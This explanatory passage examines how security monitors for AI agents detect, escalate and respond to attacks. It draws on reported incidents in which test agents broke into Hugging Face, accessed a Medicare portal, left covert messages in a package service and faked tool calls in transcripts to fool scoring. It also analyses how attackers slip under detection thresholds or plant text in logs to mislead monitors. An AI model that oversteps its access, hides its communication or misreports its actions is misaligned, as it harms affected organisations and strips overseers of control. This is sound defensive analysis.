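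OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. The agents' task was to exploit security holes, so a port sweep may have looked like a benign trigger. The alert doesn't show whether the hacking has gone beyond the test, so an analyst has to decide.

The warning on 5 July came after the agents flooded the package service with so much activity that it stopped working late on 4 July. Responders who investigated the failure found an unauthorized account and signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They closed the security hole they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other responders had found it eight days earlier. Nobody had combined what the internal team saw in May with the findings from June and July.

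The alert on 19 July came almost eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its data. The companies were next in contact after responders found the stored credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had also come across OpenAI's package service in its investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in its public statement of 21 July that its models were involved.

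OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But an attack is easier to detect once the company has studied it, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. A page also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the people who saw the June alert let the test continue.

The agents' own records weren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The fakes they found were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Either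 way, a monitor should get its events from a gateway that the agent can't alter.

### The Medicare portal

The third incident, on 18 June 2026, was the access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government agency Services Australia runs the portal. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened, depending on the day in August, and told the government 10 to 40 days after that, for a total of 84 days. The dates don't show whether Services Australia had noticed anything by the time OpenAI found out. They also don't show what drew OpenAI's attention to the access, so they are little help in working out which detection rule would have caught it sooner.

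### No known deny storm, and no known slow attack

None of the three incidents is known to have been a deliberate deny storm. The closest hint is Hugging Face's remark that its analysis separated real damage from "decoy activity", but the company doesn't explain what the decoys were or whether they were meant to distract anybody. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tampered with transcripts to fool the test's automatic scoring. The flood that broke the package service in July seems to have been a side effect of the agents' work.

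None of the incidents is known to have been deliberately slow either. GTG-1002 disguised its tasks but ran them quickly. The agents inside Hugging Face went from one server to administrator control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical timeline, found the agent somewhat cautious, but taking care not to break things is different from slowing an attack to stay below a threshold. The late discovery of the Medicare portal incident doesn't prove that the attack was slow, because a single quick access can also go unnoticed for weeks.

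The incidents show that detection can take days or weeks even without a slow attack or a deliberate flood, and that an attack can involve hundreds of agents. Because the incidents involved neither tactic, they can't show how well either works in practice.

### Counting across many agents

If 700 hijacked agents each caused two denials a minute, AegisAgent's deny-storm rule would not fire, because no single agent would reach the rule's threshold of five. Together, the agents would cause 1,400 denials a minute, or about two million a day. The slower risk-tier rule would catch each agent at its fifth denial, after about two minutes. But if the attacker slowed each agent to four denials an hour, neither rule would fire, and the agents would still cause 2,800 denials an hour.

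The figure of 700 matches the number of agents in the Hugging Face attack, but the denial rates are invented. The message board is a real example of the same effect. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in roughly five days. Each agent averaged one post every two hours, too infrequent to trigger any rate limit on a single agent, but the group as a whole posted nearly 600 an hour.

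A team can detect such a group by counting denials across the whole company instead of correlating them by agent. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents cause about 4,000 accidental denials a day, or 167 an hour. A total of 2,800 an hour is 17 times that, so even the slower version of the attack stands out.

A simple total of denials can mislead, because one agent stuck in a retry loop can cause 1,000 of them. It is better to count the number of different agents denied each minute. The retry loop then counts as one, while the attack counts as 700 in its fast version and about 47 in its slow one.

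The cost in false alarms depends heavily on when the agents work. The 1,000 agents have about 2,000 tasks with denials a day. Suppose each of these tasks adds one agent to the count for a single minute, and the tasks are independent of one another. A rule that fires at ten agents in a minute would then produce these false alarms by chance:

| When the agents work | Average number of agents with a denial per minute | False alarms by chance |
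|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 24 hours | 1.4 | One in about 11 months |
| Only during an eight-hour day | 4.2 | Five a day |

With a threshold of 20, chance alone would almost never trigger the rule, even during the eight-hour day, and the rule would still catch both versions of the attack.

Shared causes are a bigger problem than chance. If a policy change removes a permission that 300 agents use, all 300 may get a denial within a minute, and the count looks like an attack. An expired credential or a failed login service could have the same effect. The analyst gets only one alert and can quickly check whether somebody has just changed a policy. But an attacker could wait for a real change and hide the attack among the denials it causes.

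Counting across agents also misses small groups. Five hijacked agents with four denials an hour each would add one agent to the count every three minutes, too few to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. In a larger company the threshold must be higher, around 80 for 10,000 agents on an eight-hour day, so a larger group can stay below it. The company-wide count can therefore only supplement the count for each agent.

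The monitor could find smaller groups with a narrower key, for example by counting how many different agents try the same forbidden action, use the same credential or read the same stranger's document. Five agents that suddenly attempt the same change to the payroll database are suspicious even in a company with 10,000 agents. But each extra key adds false alarms, because five agents that share a faulty instruction would trigger the same alert.

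The package service might have been the right key for OpenAI to group activity by. The agents were supposed to install software from it, but about 1,200 of them used it to leave messages for one another. Counting the different agents that created new folders there might have exposed the message board within hours, if ordinary package installation rarely creates such folders. Counting denied requests wouldn't have helped, because the agents could leave messages with the same permissions they needed to install packages.

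The monitor also needs a way to tell the agents apart. Until early July, many of OpenAI's test runs used the same credential for the package service. Counting by credential would have combined their activity into one total, without showing whether it came from one agent or 1,000. The attack on Hugging Face came from many short-lived sandboxes, which divided the activity into small amounts. If the 17,600 recovered actions were spread evenly over 700 agents, each would have made only about 25 in four and a half days. Hugging Face had no reliable way to identify each agent, so counting by the servers and credentials they shared would have worked better.

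## What a monitor should do when it is overloaded or unsure

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems produced signals during the July attack, but nobody raised their severity in time. SANS, a company that trains security staff, recommends severity rules for slow attacks in which no single event is critical, so that the person on call still gets a page at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. In AegisAgent's threat model, Kumar gives the more general principle "fail toward escalation, not suppression". When a monitor is overloaded or unsure, it should raise the case for attention rather than drop it. Kumar doesn't elaborate, and the principle is harder to follow than it sounds.

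### Whether the action runs, and whether anyone hears of it

Engineers usually say that a broken control fails open if actions go ahead without it and fails closed if they stop. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a control layer for robots that is designed to fail closed, but acknowledges that this can itself cause failures in time-critical work.

Both terms describe what happens to the action. Failing toward escalation concerns whether a person learns of the problem, so a team can combine it with either. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a rule for broken logging from NIST, the US standards institute. The rule requires an organization to alert named people within a set time and, separately, to decide what else to do, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting the system down. A stricter version, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires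 a full or partial shutdown or reduced operation, unless the organization has another way to log.

| | Somebody gets an alert | Nobody gets an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The action runs | A logger breaks, the agent keeps working and the team gets a page | A guard script breaks and lets a forbidden command through |
| The action stops | The gateway can't write its records, so it blocks a payment and pages the team | A broken check refuses every command, and developers blame the agent |

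Users of the coding agent Cursor have reported both silent cases. Before an action, Cursor can run a company's own program, called a hook, and wait for it to answer "allow" or "deny". According to Cursor's *Hooks*, the action goes ahead if the hook crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer, unless the company has turned on the failClosed setting.

The forum thread *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails* describes a guard script that blocked a forbidden command in a manual test but allowed it in real use. On Windows, Cursor put an invisible character at the start of the script's input. The script couldn't read the input, and its error handling defaulted to "allow". The failClosed setting can't reliably catch this failure, because the script didn't crash and it returned a valid answer.

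In another thread, *beforeShellExecution hook*, a hook tried to block an upload of code, but Cursor ran the command because the hook's answer was badly formatted. The reply on the forum conceded that failing open "is the wrong default" for security hooks. A thread title on Cursor's forum (2026) describes the opposite fault, in which a hook that never runs results in a silent refusal.

### AegisAgent blocks what it can't record

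AegisAgent fails closed for actions that could do harm. If an agent can't reach the gateway, it can't make changes or take high-risk actions, and it can read data only if the company has explicitly allowed that. If the gateway can't write its records, it holds critical actions until it can and buffers the records of low-risk ones. If the approval channel is down, requests move to a dashboard, and the gateway refuses any that nobody answers in time.

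Detection runs separately from the gateway's decision. Under extreme load, the gateway drops events meant for detection and counts them. AegisAgent's operations plan tells the team to add detection capacity when that count rises and never to slow the gateway down. Kumar argues that an attacker could otherwise delay every agent in the company by overloading the rules.

An attack during the overload may get no alert, and dropped events affect some rules more than others. If the system drops 10% of events at random, an atomic rule misses 10% of the attacks it should catch, and a sequence rule that needs two particular events misses 19%. The deny-storm rule is barely affected, because another denial soon follows any that is dropped. A flood big enough to overload the system would therefore still trigger an alert, but the system might miss a theft that generates few events at the same time.

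A rising count of dropped events should page a security analyst as well as the engineer who adds capacity. The operations plan also has the system fill in missing events after an outage, which would help an investigation but come too late to stop the theft.

Blocking unrecorded actions also creates a risk. If the disk that holds the records is full, the gateway blocks the agent that normally clears disks, because it can't record the agent's action. A person then has to clear the disk. An attacker who fills that disk can stop every critical action in the company without hijacking any agents.

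### Elastic allows the action before it logs it

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the opposite choice. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, wrote a hook script of about 280 lines to record what Cursor did on Elastic employees' computers. When Cursor is about to run a command and waits for an answer, the script returns "allow" before writing its log entry. If the script fails, the worst result is usually a missing line in the log, and no engineer has to wait.

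Elastic decided against blocking dangerous actions in the first version because developers uninstall tools that slow them down. In about two months, the script recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 computers.

But this design can fail without anyone noticing. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so no events arrived after the rollout, even though Elastic's deployment tool reported success on every computer. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hook or edit the script, and an attacker who controls that developer's account might do the same.

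Elastic therefore treats a lack of events from an active computer as a signal to investigate. The totals come to roughly 200 events per computer per day, so a full working day without any would stand out on a computer whose owner uses Cursor daily. A single missing event would be hard to notice, even though it may be the only record of a theft. Elastic also recommends keeping a separate inventory of installed agents to find computers that have Cursor but send no events.

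Failing open suits Elastic's script because the script was never meant to block anything, so a fault removes no protection. It is harder to defend in a tool that is meant to block things. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes an open-source connection between coding agents and a security scanner. The connection lets everything through if it can't reach the scanner or read its answer, on the grounds that a technical fault shouldn't stop a developer's work. An attacker who could overload the scanner could then get anything through unscanned.

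A company can choose differently for different checks. *Enum FailMode*, the docs.rs documentation of a small software library, describes a default of "fail open, log loudly", in which the action runs and the software logs a warning. The library reserves failing closed for checks such as those that protect personal data. This division seems sensible, provided that somebody reads the warnings.

### More cases than anyone can read

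Escalation is limited by how many cases analysts can read. Two analysts who each work eight hours a day and need five minutes per case can read 192 cases a day. Suppose a monitor checks a million tool calls a day and escalates the one in 1,000 it is unsure about. The analysts can read only 19% of the resulting 1,000 cases, and the rest go unread that day, just as if the monitor had dropped them. A real attack among the 1,000 has about a one in five chance of being seen that day, and alert fatigue would probably lower that chance further.

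The principle still holds if the monitor escalates the overload itself. After grouping, which keeps every event, it could send analysts the 192 most serious cases and one alert that 808 others are waiting. The alert would show a manager that most of the queue is unread, which nobody would otherwise know. The company might then bring in more reviewers, or require approval for one type of action until the backlog is gone.

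This still leaves the monitor to choose which 192 cases count as the most serious, and an attacker will try to influence that choice.

### Freezes that an attacker can provoke

The software could also act without waiting for an analyst. AegisAgent's design has five levels of automation, and a company is supposed to start at the lowest.

| Level | What the software does on its own |
|---|---|
| L0 | Collects events and shows them on a timeline |
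| L1 | Gathers background on high-risk events |
| L2 | Assigns a severity, opens an incident and recommends a response |
| L3 | Carries out safe containment, sends high-risk actions for approval and denies critical ones |
| L4 | Handles the case from detection to final report, while people supervise the steps with a high impact |

According to the design's June 2026 status list, people could freeze an agent, revoke its access or quarantine a tool server by hand, but the code to trigger these responses automatically wasn't finished. Therefore, nobody has yet seen how well the upper levels work in practice.

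As with the deny-storm rule, an attacker can provoke an automatic freeze to shut down a useful agent. Koutidis and colleagues list this among the goals of an attacker who plants text in logs. Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* gives a damaging example, in which a language model that responds to incidents could misread the evidence, or follow planted instructions, and cut off the server that checks everyone's logins.

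Kumar's first reply is that a freeze is reversible. Reversibility limits the damage from a single mistaken freeze, but not from repeated freezes. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate each freeze and release the agent, an outsider who can trigger a freeze with a malicious email needs only 16 emails to keep a customer-service agent frozen for an eight-hour day. If the evidence points to that email and not to a stolen token, the company would do better to freeze only the current run or block the sender.

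AegisAgent also limits how often automatic responses may happen. This stops an attacker from getting every agent in the company frozen within a minute, but an attacker could also exploit the limit. If the limit were ten freezes an hour, an attacker could get ten harmless agents frozen and then attack with an eleventh. The operations plan doesn't state the limit or what happens once it is reached. To fail toward escalation, the software would have to page a person about the eleventh agent.

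The graded levels are the more convincing reply, because they let a company automate a response only where the evidence is good enough. If p is the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of a mistaken freeze and L the loss that a justified one prevents, a freeze pays off on average when

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose C is $200 and L is $20,000, which puts the threshold at about 1%. In the earlier example, an alert about a sensitive read and an external write had a 0.1% chance of being a theft, so freezing on that alert alone would cost about $200,000 for each $20,000 loss prevented. When the same agent also produced a deny storm, the chance rose to about 5%, which would justify a freeze. A company could therefore send only a notification for the alert alone and freeze the agent when both signs appear. But someone who wants to provoke a freeze can produce both signs deliberately, so p is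 reliable only as long as few people try.

Kumar suggests that a second person confirm any decision to revoke access. Revocation takes longer to undo than a freeze because somebody has to issue a new token, so the extra check makes sense for an agent that many people depend on. The check is optional in AegisAgent, and it delays revocation, especially on nights and weekends, when a second person is harder to find. A freeze in the meantime stops calls through the gateway, but it won't stop a thief who uses a stolen token directly on another system, so one person's decision should be enough to revoke a token that has clearly leaked.

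Koutidis and colleagues tried a more cautious arrangement where a person had to approve every response that their model chose from its short list. In a live test with 54 simulated alerts, the model made 41 proposals, none of which ran because nobody approved them. In 36, it correctly proposed blocking the address of someone guessing passwords. In one, it chose the right response but the wrong target, and the software that checks targets would have rejected it. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when the problem was a misused account, which would have left the account open to the attacker. Each proposal took between 19 and 58 seconds, so most of the delay in practice would come from waiting for the person.

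### Who may lower an alert's priority

Software can easily raise a case for analysts' attention, but reviewing it takes them a lot of time, so other cases have to move down in priority. Security engineers disagree about whether a risk score or a language model should be allowed to move cases down.

Kumar bars both from decisions because attackers write part of the evidence. Two earlier plans for AegisAgent would have used six language models to sort, investigate and respond to alerts. All six would have read material such as the bug report that hijacked the agent, so an attacker could have planted a line telling them to mark the incident as low severity. Kumar replaced five of the models with ordinary code. The sixth summarizes an incident after it has been closed. It has no tools and can't change the outcome.

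Scores are open to a similar objection. If a call goes through whenever its text scores below 80 for signs of prompt injection, an attacker can reword the text until it scores 79. AegisAgent's gateway instead checks where the text came from, which rewording doesn't change. A classifier can make a source's trust label stricter but can't relax it. ClawSentry similarly makes it easier for a model to raise a risk level than to lower it.

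Kumar makes one exception, though, by allowing scores to sort the analysts' queue in AegisAgent's design. If the analysts can read only 192 of 1,000 cases, the order determines which 808 go unread, so a score can suppress an alert in practice even though it formally can't. The danger is small for now because the score depends only on the action's risk category, but it would grow if the team added the anomaly score that the design allows for.

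### Records that attackers can write to

Research on a related kind of agent supports Kumar's worry. Some companies use language model agents to run their servers. These agents read telemetry (the logs and measurements that software produces) and propose or carry out repairs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to, since logs often contain text from users.

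*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) showed that outsiders without special access could get misleading entries into the telemetry. The entries suggested a plausible but false cause for a fault, and the agent responded with a "repair" that weakened the system's security.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with three test applications, two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The manipulation succeeded in about 90% of them, meaning that the agent settled on the harmful repair. Another language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers confirmed its verdicts in a sample of 20 runs. The more advanced setup resisted somewhat better but still failed 82% of the time. Both models were old by the time of the conference, so current ones may do better.

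These agents were repairing servers, not sorting alerts, but a model that believes a false explanation for a fault may also believe one for an alert. The check that Koutidis and colleagues built gives limited reassurance, because its 200 malicious inputs came from public collections of attempts to make models misbehave. Some of those attempts were disguised, but they look different from a log entry with a believable wrong diagnosis.

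Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that removes text outsiders could have supplied before the agent reads the telemetry. It blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, because telemetry mostly follows fixed formats and what a user typed rarely matters for diagnosing a fault. AegisAgent's events similarly contain labels and hashes instead of the text. For security alerts, removing the text loses more information, because the attacker's text is often the best evidence of an attack. An analyst who sees only that an agent read "untrusted external content" can't tell a malicious bug report from a clumsy one.

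### The case for scores and models

Fixed rules catch only what someone anticipated. Kumar concedes that AegisAgent's rules can miss new kinds of attack, but accepts this in return for detection that planted text can't manipulate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff. Rules can offer formal guarantees but cover new failures poorly, while a monitor built on a language model inherits the unreliability of the agents it watches.

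The stronger argument for letting checks lower a case as well as raise it is the volume of false alarms. If checks could only raise cases, ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless tasks would together flag 9.6%, or about 1,900 of the 20,000 tasks a day at the company with 1,000 agents. Two analysts could not read them all. Learned filters have removed around 90% of analysts' work in tests, and a language model sorting security signals helped reveal the attack on Hugging Face. A company that refuses such help may end up with a monitor that can't be deceived but produces more alerts than its analysts have time to read.

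Koutidis and colleagues measured the effect of letting a small, fast model clear log entries before they reached the full check for planted instructions. The full check alone took 14 seconds for a typical entry and caught 94.5% of attacks. When the small model could clear any entry it classified as harmless, the typical time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58.0%. When the full check had to confirm each "harmless" verdict, the share rose to 95.0%, but the time savings disappeared. Koutidis and colleagues also tried a filter of fixed rules that could block an entry but never clear one. It caught one attack that the full check had missed and caused no additional false alarms.

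That favours Kumar on who may close a case, at least where the model is small, but it doesn't settle who should order the queue. Using a model to order it seems worth the risk if analysts also read some of the cases the model ranks lowest. Suppose a model ranks 900 alerts a day as unimportant and analysts check 30 of them at random, which takes two and a half hours. If 1% of the 900 are real, the analysts have a 26% chance of finding at least one each day and an 88% chance within a week. An attacker can't affect the random choice by writing something into a log. But if an attack leaves a single alert, that alert has only a one in 30 chance of being checked.

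The software could also safely lower an alert's priority if it used only records that the attacker can't change. When a billing agent reads customer data and sends an email, ordinary code can check, without a model, whether the address matches the one on file for that customer. If it does, the alert is very likely about an invoice and can move down. This check would remove many of the benign triggers from analysts' queues. The company would need to know which records its agents can edit, because a hijacked billing agent with permission to update customer details could change the address first.
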